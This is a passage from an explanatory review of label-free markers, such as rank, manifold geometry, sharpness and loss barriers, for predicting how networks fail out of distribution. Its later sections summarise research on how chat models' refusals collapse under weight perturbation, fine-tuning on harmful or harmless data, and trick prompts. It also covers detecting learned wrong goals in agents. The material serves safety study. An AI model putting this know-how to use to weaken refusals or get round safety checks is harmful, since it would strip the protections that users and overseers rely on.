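A higher rank should go with fewer errors, so a negative correlation is the desired result. Rank predicted errors in distribution but failed on the other two tasks. The final models differed by only 2.8 percentage points on Basque, though, which left little difference to predict. When Whetten and colleagues measured both rank and Basque errors after 50,000 steps, the correlation was −0.89. Rank may have identified the models that were learning slowly, most of which later caught up. In distribution, a developer with some labels could predict the final error rate at least as well from an early labelled test, which had a correlation of 0.95 with it.

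Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, asked whether effective rank predicts anything that ID loss does not. They trained 108 small language models that varied in size, amount of training text and training settings. They mostly analyzed the *unembedding matrix*, the table of weights that turns a model's last features into a score for each word or word fragment, but they also measured the effective rank of the features themselves. The OOD inputs were code in many programming languages.

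Effective rank correlated with OOD loss, but most of the correlation disappeared after controlling for all the training settings. For the unembedding matrix, the rank correlation was −0.67, so models with a higher effective rank tended to do better, but it shrank to −0.13 with the controls. For the features, it was 0.83, so models with a higher effective rank tended to do worse, and it shrank to 0.12. Adding either measure did not improve predictions based on model size, compute and amount of training text. ID loss, in contrast, had a nearly linear relation with OOD loss.

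Training settings strongly affect rank. Larger batches raised the rank of the unembedding matrix, but performance improved only up to a point and then got worse. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, also raised the rank, but whether it helped or hurt performance depended on the model's size. Among models with 28 million parameters and an in-distribution loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. A difference in rank between two of these models might therefore reflect their batch sizes more than how well they would perform.

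An extremely low rank did indicate a problem in some of the smallest models, which were trained with little weight decay. These models performed well, but got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues stored their weights at lower precision to save memory. The results may not carry over to current systems, because the largest model in the study had only 75 million parameters and batch size had less effect on rank in the larger models.

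Li and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion parameters. During pretraining, the effective rank of the features fell sharply, rose two- to threefold, then fell again, while the training loss decreased almost steadily. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, most of the improvement came during the second fall, so a developer who stopped training when the rank was highest would have missed it.

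In Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, too, a higher rank did not always go with better performance. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, steadily raised the rank. In a separate experiment, they took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same dataset of conversations. The later checkpoints had a higher rank and did better on held-out conversations from that dataset, but their loss on a different set of instructions increased. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the rank. The model then solved more mathematics problems within 16 attempts but fewer within 256, perhaps because its attempts had become less varied. These results are only correlations, because none of the experiments changed the rank while keeping everything else the same.

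Li and colleagues also tested how much the strongest directions matter by removing the top ten from the features of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions barely changed, going from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 22.5%, about what guessing would give. The weak directions, which participation ratio nearly ignores, therefore hold most of what the model needs for this task.

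Developers might also use rank as an alarm during training. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* tested a monitor that combines such measures on deliberately spoiled training runs, for example ones with duplicated data. The monitor detected every kind of damage, but it gave a warning before the loss on held-out text did in only one of nine tests, and it raised false alarms on healthy runs. With duplicated data, the rank rose as the model got worse, so an alarm triggered by falling rank would have missed the damage.

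### Compression within classes

The measures so far treat all inputs alike. For a classifier, researchers can also examine each class's manifold, the cloud of activation vectors for inputs in that class.

Classifiers tend to compress these clouds. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described *neural collapse*: late in training, the activation vectors of each class shrink towards their average. A common measure of it is

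$$\text{NC1}=\frac1P\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance between class averages and † a form of matrix inverse. Suppose there are two classes that vary in a single direction, with a variance of 1 within classes and 4 between them. NC1 is then $\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=0.125$. If training shrinks the variance within classes to 0.04, NC1 falls to 0.005.

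Compression also increases from layer to layer, which Masarczyk and colleagues called the *tunnel effect* in 2023. In the later layers, the numerical rank of the features for OOD inputs drops, and so does the accuracy of linear probes trained on those features.

Compression is not clearly harmful. Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers with better ID test accuracy tend to have lower-dimensional features in their last layer. Galanti and colleagues found in 2022 that if a network has learned from enough classes and examples, collapse can extend to classes absent from training, so the compressed features still separate the new classes. But Zhu and colleagues reported in 2023 that making features more varied improved OOD performance. The studies of the tunnel effect and neural collapse mostly compared layers of one network, while a developer usually has to choose between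 networks.

### Dimension, radius and utility

A compressed cloud may be easy to separate from other clouds, or it may have shrunk in ways that don't affect the classifier. Measures from the GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) framework are meant to distinguish these cases. They are based on whether a flat boundary can separate the clouds of two classes after both are projected onto a random subspace. If the clouds are compact and far apart, it probably can, even when the subspace has few dimensions. The *critical number* $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which the projected clouds are separable with probability of at least one half. A lower value means that the classes are easier to separate.

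GLUE expresses this number through three properties of the clouds:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

- The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which inputs of the same class differ.
- The effective radius $R$ is the size of those differences relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin.
- The effective utility $\Psi$, between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently the network's compression of each class helps to separate it from the others. Shrinking the clouds without making them easier to separate lowers it.

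For two classes with $D=10$, $R=1$ and $\Psi=0.9$, the critical number is $20/(0.9\times2)\approx11.1$. Halving the dimension reduces it to 5.6, halving the radius reduces it to 4.4, and halving the utility doubles it to 22.2.

Unlike participation ratio, these measures weight inputs unequally. The calculation repeatedly draws a random direction and finds the points in each cloud that most constrain the boundary, called *anchor points*. It then computes all three properties from these points, so an unusual cow that the network almost confuses with a camel counts for more than a typical one. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) tracks how networks learn using a simpler version of the formula, equivalent to setting $\Psi$ to 1. It finds that classes become easier to separate as a network learns features specific to its task.

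In the formula, a low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but a low dimension is also treated as a marker of OOD failure. Proponents of this marker attribute the failure to overspecialization, meaning that a network can make its training classes very easy to separate by dropping differences that other tasks would need.

### Networks with similar accuracy and different features

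Chou and colleagues, who defined ID-only markers in a 2026 paper, tested this idea on small images. They trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using five families of architecture. For each architecture, they used 96 combinations of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, two optimizers and three random seeds. All the networks had over 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on held-out ones.

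The OOD inputs were images of new classes, from CIFAR-100 and from a shrunken version of ImageNet. A network trained on ten classes has no output for a new one, so Chou and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear probe on its features, using labelled images of the new classes. They measured OOD performance by the probe's test accuracy. They computed the markers from CIFAR-10 images only.

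Networks with almost the same ID accuracy differed greatly in OOD performance. The markers varied in how well they predicted this difference:

| Marker, computed on ID images | Relation to OOD performance |
|---|---|
| Effective dimension, effective utility, participation ratio | Strong and consistent across architectures |
| Numerical rank | Strong in most settings, with exceptions such as one VGG network |
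| Neural collapse, confidence, entropy of the outputs | Weaker or less consistent |
| ID accuracy, sparsity, covariance between units | Weak and inconsistent |

Higher dimension and utility were associated with better OOD performance. This association held for both optimizers, several network sizes and both sets of new classes. The results were also similar when Chou and colleagues computed the markers on training images instead of held-out ones.

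Participation ratio did well here even though it does not measure how the classes relate to each other, so the more elaborate measures may be unnecessary for ranking networks like these. All the networks learned from the same ten classes, conditions far from those in which Galanti and colleagues found that collapsed features transfer well.

### Choosing between two published versions

Chou and colleagues then applied the markers to a choice developers often face, which set of trained weights to use. The PyTorch library offers two sets for many image networks, and most users would choose the second, v2, because it has higher accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers tested 20 architectures on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, food and skin lesions. They again measured OOD performance with a linear probe on the frozen features.

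The rule was to choose the version with both the higher effective dimension and the higher effective utility. If either difference was within the measurement error, the rule gave no verdict. One network, MobileNet-V3, illustrates a typical case:

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 13.07 | 10.06 |
| Effective utility | 0.956 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Flowers | 89.7% | 85.8% |
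| Aircraft | 41.6% | 34.9% |
| Pets | 89.2% | 91.1% |

The rule selected v1, which was better on seven of the nine datasets. With the same radius for both versions, the formula implies that v2 needs about 20% fewer dimensions to separate ImageNet classes, which fits its higher ImageNet accuracy.

Overall, the rule picked the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues give 37% for choosing by ID accuracy. The text says that the rule reached a verdict on 15 architectures, but the table of results lists 14, and 14 architectures with nine datasets each make 126 comparisons. The 37% seems to come from a different set, since it matches 67 correct choices out of 180, the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures. Counting from the table gives a fairer comparison on the same 126 cases:

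| Way of choosing | Convolutional networks (99 cases) | Vision transformers (27 cases) | All (126 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher dimension and utility | 80 (81%) | 12 (44%) | 92 (73%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 26 (26%) | 14 (52%) | 40 (32%) |
| Always v1 | 73 (74%) | 12 (44%) | 85 (67%) |

The last row shows that little of the rule's success depends on the geometry of each network. The rule chose v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing v1 would have been right 85 times. The rule's seven extra correct choices all come from WideResNet-50, the one architecture where it chose v2. This is only weak evidence for the rule because it comes from a single architecture. The nine results for each architecture are also not independent, because they all use the same two sets of features.

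The rule did no better than chance on three vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For the largest, it selected v1 and was right on only one dataset. For v1, the developers had trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet, on top of features learned from other images, while for v2 they had fine-tuned the whole network. This is an unusual difference, and a marker that works for comparing two training recipes may not work for it.

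Because the markers use only ID data, the rule's prediction for each architecture was the same across all nine datasets. It was right for 13 of the 14 architectures on flowers but only four on pets, where the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy did better for 11. One likely reason is that ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so specializing on ImageNet helps with recognizing pets.

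Chou and colleagues also tried other markers and combinations on the same task, including neural collapse, numerical rank and participation ratio. These had success rates of 62% to 76%, so some did slightly better than the main pair. Because each marker was scored on its own set of comparisons, some of these rates may be no better than always choosing v1. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers or cars instead of training a probe, v1 sometimes learned faster at the start, but both ended at a similar level.

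### When the markers do not apply

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of the same ten classes with corruptions such as noise, fog or pixelation. The networks could classify these without a probe. ID accuracy was the best predictor of performance on these images, though an imperfect one, and the relation with compression did not hold. The markers therefore help predict performance on new classes but not on corrupted images of familiar ones. A developer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can't tell whether to prefer the network with the higher ID accuracy or the one with the higher dimension.

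High dimension does not guarantee good generalization either. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional class manifolds and generalize poorly, because their features vary in many ways unrelated to the task. The marker is useful only for comparing networks that have already learned the task about equally well. Even then, it has no fixed threshold. An effective dimension of 10 was the higher value for some architectures and the lower one for others, so a single network's value is of little use on its own.

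The use of linear probes is a more basic limitation. A probe replaces the network's own output layer with a new one, trained on labelled examples of the new task. It therefore measures whether the features could be reused, not how the network will handle OOD inputs without retraining. For example, Kina and Petersen's chest X-ray network had apparently learned signs of the disease but was still misled by the chest drain, so a probe could have found useful features even though the network was giving wrong answers.

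### Rich features and learned goals

Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and utility may indicate reliance on spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow. This is plausible, but they did not test it on data with a known spurious correlation. A network's answers could also depend on the grass even if it has many rich features.

The same applies to goals. Two agents trained on CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level could share every layer except the last, with features for the positions of the coin, the wall, the enemies and the obstacles. The last layer of one agent steers towards the coin, and that of the other towards the wall. On training levels, both agents take the same actions and have identical feature matrices, so their effective ranks and participation ratios are equal. If the classes for the manifold measures are the correct actions, $D$, $R$ and $\Psi$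 are equal too. Any measure computed only from these features on ID inputs is the same for both agents, so it can't be used to predict which one will ignore a coin that has been moved.

Real agents with different goals would probably have different features. An agent that runs to the end of the level doesn't need to recognize the coin, so training might remove the coin from its features and slightly reduce their effective rank. But effective rank depends only on the number and strength of the directions, so it would not change if the network lost the direction for the coin and gained an equally strong one for the colour of the sky. Batch size and weight decay can also change the rank by much more than adding or removing one direction would. Measures of drift during fine-tuning avoid part of this problem because they track directions with a known meaning.

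Rank could be somewhat more informative about capability. If an agent's features have collapsed so far that they no longer contain the coin's position, no last layer can make the agent seek the coin. Shah and colleagues would count this as a capability failure. A probe trained to find the coin in levels where it has been moved would test more directly whether the features contain its position. The probe would need the coin's position as a label, which the game can supply automatically, but not a judgement of the agent's behaviour. If the probe succeeded, the developer would know that the agent can represent the coin, but not whether reaching it is the agent's goal.

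One could train two groups of agents with the same settings, except that the coin is always at the end of the level for one group and is moved in a few levels for the other. One could then compare the geometry of their representations on levels where the coin is at the end. A consistent difference would suggest that learning the wrong goal affects the features. Chou and colleagues say their approach has yet to be extended to reinforcement learning.

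## Sharpness of the loss

*Sharpness*, or how much a model's training loss rises when its weights change slightly, is another ID-only marker.

The loss is like a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training ends near the bottom of a valley, which may be flat or steep. The usual argument for flat valleys is that a shift in the data moves the landscape a little while the weights stay fixed, so the loss rises less if the valley is flat. For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ and its training loss is $cw^2$, training sets the weight to 0. If the shift then moves the valley by 0.1, the loss rises to $0.01c$, which is 0.01 in a flat valley with $c=1$ and 1 in a steep one with $c=100$. The argument assumes that the landscape keeps its shape, which may not be true for a large shift, such as one where the cows in every image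 now stand on sand.

### Definitions

Let $L(w)$ be the training loss at weights $w$, and let $\rho$ be the size of the change. *Average sharpness* uses random changes $\delta$, and *worst-case sharpness* uses the most harmful change of limited size:

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\rho^2I)}\big[L(w+\delta)\big]-L(w),\qquad S_{\max}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

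For small changes around a minimum, average and worst-case sharpness both depend on the *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Average sharpness is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where the trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Worst-case sharpness is about $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction.

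These definitions have a flaw that Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Consider a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, with one training example whose input and correct output are both 1. Its squared error is

$$L=(w_1w_2-1)^2,\qquad \operatorname{tr}(H)=2\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so the two networks do equally well on any OOD data. Yet the trace is 4 for the first and about 200 for the second. In many real networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 also changes the trace without changing any output.

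*Adaptive sharpness*, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes each change proportional to the size of the weight. In the average version, $\delta_i$ has standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$. In a common worst-case version, $|\delta_i|$ can be at most $\rho|w_i|$. This removes the discrepancy:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| Average sharpness, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.02 | 1.00 |
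| Adaptive average sharpness, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident, which lowers its loss and its sharpness without changing its predictions. Researchers can correct for this by normalizing the outputs before measuring sharpness.

### Tests on modern networks

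Until 2023, most of the evidence for sharpness came from convolutional networks trained on small images. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and pretrained models. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two models always makes more errors and −1 if it always makes fewer.

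The language models were 50 of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT copies. Their OOD data came from HANS, which tests whether a model predicts that one sentence implies another merely because they share words. The OOD data for the image models consisted of artistic renditions, sketches and photographs selected because they fool classifiers.

| Models | Relation between sharpness and OOD error |
|---|---|
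| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Negative on all three kinds of image |
| 50 BERT copies | Correlation of at most 0.04 |

A negative correlation means that the flatter models did worse, the opposite of what the landscape argument implies. On the HANS pairs that test word overlap, the BERT copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, so there was plenty of variation to predict.

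Andriushchenko and colleagues then returned to small images, in case the larger datasets or newer architectures were responsible for their earlier results. They trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images.

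Sharpness followed the learning rate, the size of the steps in training, more closely than it followed errors, and larger steps led to flatter solutions. When a network starts from random weights, larger steps can also improve its accuracy, so flatness and accuracy go together. But fine-tuning CLIP with larger steps does more damage to features that the model learned from a much bigger dataset, and OOD accuracy falls. This may explain why the flatter CLIP models did worse.

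The paper also gives a simple model in which the best definition of sharpness depends on the data. The model is linear with coefficients $\beta_i$, each the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and its worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), at 1 against 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, at 1 against 0.4. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when all of them matter about equally. A developer would have to know which case applies before choosing a measure.

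### Sharpness of single layers

*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) looked at the sharpness of single layers as well as whole networks. Fine-tuning CLIP can reduce its OOD accuracy, so developers sometimes take a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. For some fine-tuned models, one of these averages is more accurate than the original CLIP on OOD images, while for others none is.

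Overall sharpness did not distinguish failing from successful models among nine fine-tuned models, and flatter models again tended to do worse. The sharpness of individual layers was more informative. The two failing models examined layer by layer each had at least one layer with sharpness near zero. In two successful models, such a layer appeared at the mixture with the highest accuracy, just before accuracy began to fall. When Abdollahpoorrostam set a random half of the weights in such layers to zero before mixing, two failing models no longer collapsed.

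This evidence comes from very few models, and extreme flatness was the sign of OOD failure. The method is also not label-free, because it computes the loss on labelled OOD images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later results are more favourable to sharpness, but most concern narrower questions. In their 2026 benchmark, Nakai and colleagues used various measures to choose among small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. They scored each choice from 0 (the best network available) to 1 (the worst).

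| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, scaled by the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Lowest ordinary sharpness | 0.144 |
| Highest ID validation accuracy | 0.178 |
| Random | 0.394 |

Sharpness did slightly better than ID accuracy, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A network that does badly on both sets of images also has a small gap, so a small gap does not imply high accuracy. In the architecture the paper examines most closely, many of the measures ranked networks that differed only in learning rate no better than chance.

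*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found significant correlations between sharpness and error on five of six OOD datasets. However, it seems to have measured sharpness separately on each dataset, which would require that dataset's labels.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) redefines sharpness using the entropy of the Hessian. This measure is also immune to the rescaling problem, and the paper reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired sharpness with measures of a network's complexity, such as the overall size of its outputs. They tested only ID generalization, counting how often a network that was both flatter and simpler than another failed to generalize better. Suitable pairs of measures worked well in many settings, but only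 when sharpness was measured with fairly large changes to the weights. The Hessian, which describes infinitely small changes, sometimes failed.

They also point out that penalizing a quantity in training can be useful even if that quantity is not a good predictor. *Sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that favors flat solutions, often improves accuracy, but this does not imply that the flatter of two trained models is better.

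For large language models, the choice of sharpness definition also depends on how much compute it requires. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts the outcome of fine-tuning from a short trial run, using average sharpness as one of its signals. It does not use the trace of the Hessian because estimates of the trace are unstable and require too much compute at that scale.

Sharpness can help rank similar small networks on ID data and on mildly corrupted images. It failed to identify which of the fine-tuned BERT copies had learned the wrong rule, and none of these later results shows that it can do so for any group of fine-tuned models.

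### Straight paths between models

The loss landscape was more informative about those BERT copies when researchers looked at the ground between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of copies with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and measured the ID loss of their mixtures, $\alpha w_A+(1-\alpha)w_B$, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The height of the barrier between two models is

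$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha w_A+(1-\alpha)w_B\big)-\alpha L(w_A)-(1-\alpha)L(w_B)\Big].$$

Measuring the barrier only from the ends of the path can miss a bump in the middle of a dip. If the loss at five evenly spaced points along the path is 1.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, the barrier is zero because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But there is a barrier of 0.4 between the second and fourth points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any section of the path.

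The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. Models in the smaller cluster mostly ignored word order and did badly on the HANS pairs that test word overlap. Models in the larger cluster did better on those pairs but tended to assume wrongly that a sentence implies any clause it contains. ("Unless the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply that the doctor left.) A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the word-overlap pairs much better than its sharpness did.

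Models that recognize whether two questions have the same meaning also formed clusters with different OOD behaviour. Models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued, so a developer might be able to identify a model's strategy early.

The method needs other models with compatible weights and known strategies. A low barrier shows only that two models are probably alike, and identifying each cluster's strategy required HANS, which has labels. A developer with such a test could run it directly on the new model. If every available model has learned the same wrong rule, there may be only one cluster and no warning. Agreement has the same weakness. The clusters may also be specific to certain tasks, since earlier studies of image classifiers mostly found no barriers between fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network.

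### The safety basin

The same idea applies to a language model's refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions, scaling each layer's change to the size of its weights. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted how many it did not refuse. The models kept refusing under small changes, but beyond a certain distance their refusals collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models keep refusing the *safety basin*.

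Their VISAGE score is the average of 100 minus the percentage of successful harmful requests, over random changes up to half the size of the weights. The formula leaves out versions that comply with everything, so it reflects the depth of the basin more than its width. They compared it with what happened when they fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples:

| Model | VISAGE | Compliance before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
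|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score held up slightly better, but with only two models, the order had a 50% chance of being right by luck. Both models were also unsafe after ten examples, so the higher score would have been falsely reassuring. The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the default prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

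A wide basin offers little protection against fine-tuning because fine-tuning does not move the weights at random. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded with 99% confidence that refusals in Qwen2.5-7B survive small weight changes in over 90% of directions. In the worst direction, a very small change was enough for every model they tested to lose its abilities. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights in close to the worst direction for refusals, while fine-tuning on data similar to the original training data behaved more like a random change. Larger models had wider basins.

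Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Fragile* that even light random noise in the weights, or storing them at lower precision, can substantially weaken the refusals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This model had the highest VISAGE score of the four that Peng and colleagues tested. The results may not conflict, because the two papers scale their noise differently. Liu, Wu and colleagues also define robustness by the average sharpness of the safety-training loss, while Peng and colleagues detected refusals by keywords.

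### Predicting damage from fine-tuning

If only a few directions are dangerous, a developer could check whether a fine-tuning update moves along them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose the score

$$\text{overlap}=\Delta w^{\top}F\,\Delta w,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the weights and $F$, the *Fisher matrix*, measures how strongly a change in each direction affects the probabilities of safe answers. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 100 and all others 0.01. Moving 0.1 along the first gives a score of 1, while moving 0.1 along any other gives 0.0001.

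They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets. When they updated all the weights, bad medical and financial advice (the kind of data that can cause emergent misalignment) scored about as high as openly harmful data, and ordinary data scored lower. The score did not flag 100 ordinary-looking instructions that other researchers' method had selected as likely to weaken refusals. It also had no clear relation to harm with LoRA, a very common method that trains small additional matrices and needs fewer computing resources. A developer can calculate the score before testing the model on harmful requests, but only after fine-tuning, because the score requires the updated weights.

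Springer and colleagues also argue that an update that initially avoids the sensitive directions can curve into them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along those directions early in training grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the training time could then multiply the damage by 16.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness before and after fine-tuning in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix for each part of the network. Safety training made the loss on refusals about 100 times flatter in most layers. This flatness did not predict the failure that followed. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost all harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them. Sharpness in one part of the last layer was then 11.2 times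 higher for refusals, but only 1.2 times higher for answers to science questions, on which accuracy fell by about 10%.

Part of this pattern may come from the measure. It uses squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are small when the model is nearly certain to refuse. In a model that only chooses between refusing and complying, the squared gradient at the output is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusal. This is 0.0001 at $p=0.99$ and 0.25 at $p=0.5$. The rise in sharpness may therefore be a result of weaker refusals rather than an early sign of them.

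The fine-tuned models still had an internal signal for refusal, but a signal for compliance outweighed it. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning changed the shape of Llama-3 8B's loss surface much less on harmful content (1.46%) than on general data (20.37%).

### Changed weights and new inputs

These experiments change the weights and keep the requests the same, but a deployed model usually has fixed weights and receives new requests. Sun and colleagues' models, for instance, refused far less often when controlling a robot than in chat, with the same weights. Similarly, in a small test by Peng and colleagues, four of six prompts designed to trick LLaMA2-7B-chat succeeded, even though the model has a clear safety basin. Slightly perturbed versions of the model were more likely to refuse these prompts.

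Chen and colleagues argue that the two kinds of fragility are related. A network's first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $W$ can produce every possible output, then for any change $\Delta W$ in the weights there is a change $\Delta x$ in the input with the same effect:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x=W(x+\Delta x).$$

For example, if $W=2$ and $x=3$, raising either the weight to 2.1 or the input to 3.15 gives 6.3. If a small change to these weights breaks a refusal, some altered input must break it too, though that input may not correspond to any real text. A model that tolerates small changes around familiar requests can still fail when it has to control a robot arm.

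### Two goals with the same training loss

The main objection to using sharpness to detect a wrong goal is that sharpness depends on the training loss, which is the same for two goals that training does not distinguish, such as the two in CoinRun.

One reply is that sharpness also depends on the loss at nearby weights, where the two solutions may differ. Suppose a network receives the direction of the coin, $a$, and the direction of the end of the level, $b$, and its output is $w_1w_2a+vb$. In training, both directions are always 1 and the correct output is 1, so the loss is $(w_1w_2+v-1)^2$. Two solutions with zero loss are:

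| | Weights $(w_1,w_2,v)$ | Trace of the Hessian | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the coin | (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| Follows the end of the level | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Even after the correction for rescaling, the end-of-level solution is flatter than the coin solution, but only because the network needs one weight to use the end of the level and two to use the coin. If the coin needed one weight and the end of the level needed two, the coin solution would be flatter. The curvature depends on how the network computes its answer, and a developer who sees a value of 2 cannot tell which goal the network follows.

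The BERT copies are the closest real test of this reply because they had nearly equal ID accuracy but had learned different rules. Any difference in their sharpness was too small or too inconsistent to be useful, but the barriers between them were informative. The small example also has a barrier, since the loss rises from zero to 0.0625 halfway between the two solutions. To use that barrier, a developer would first need another way to find a network that follows the coin.

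## Reading the learned rule from attention patterns

A network's activations on ID inputs might show which rule it has learned, even when its accuracy and sharpness do not. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this by training hundreds of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data that fit two different rules. They then examined each network on ID inputs to predict which rule it would follow on inputs where the two disagree.

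### The bracket task

Each network reads a string of up to 40 round brackets and answers True or False. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$, and let $n$ be the length of the string. Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal counts: the answer is True if $o(n)=c(n)$.
- Properly nested: the answer is True if $o(n)=c(n)$ and also $o(j)\ge c(j)$ for every $j$, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

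| String | Equal counts | Properly nested | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `)(()` | True | False | OOD test |

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither, so a network can classify every ID string correctly with either rule. The 1,000 OOD strings all have equal counts but improper nesting. Li and colleagues scored the answers by the nested rule, so a network that follows that rule gets 100% on them and one that only checks for equal counts gets 0%.

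They trained 270 networks with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, three strengths of weight decay and 15 combinations of random seeds. All of the networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy. On the OOD strings, the networks' answers fell into clusters. One cluster scored close to 0% and another scored high, although only three networks followed the nested rule on every string.

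A third cluster, of 18 networks, scored about 55%. These networks answered True whenever the first bracket was an opening one, and their score matches the share of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket. They did not use this rule in distribution, where it would have given the right answer for only about 75% of strings. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it on ID strings but not on others. Many other one-layer networks seem to have used it for a time before they settled on equal counts.

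### Heads that track nesting

A transformer moves information between positions through *attention heads*. At each position, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones. These networks produce their answer at an end marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues looked at how much weight each head places on each bracket from that marker.

A position *violates* nesting if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its weights on violating positions from its weights on the others. The table shows three heads with invented weights on the ID string `()))`. The rest of each head's weight falls on the start and end markers.

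| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Violation | no | no | yes | yes |
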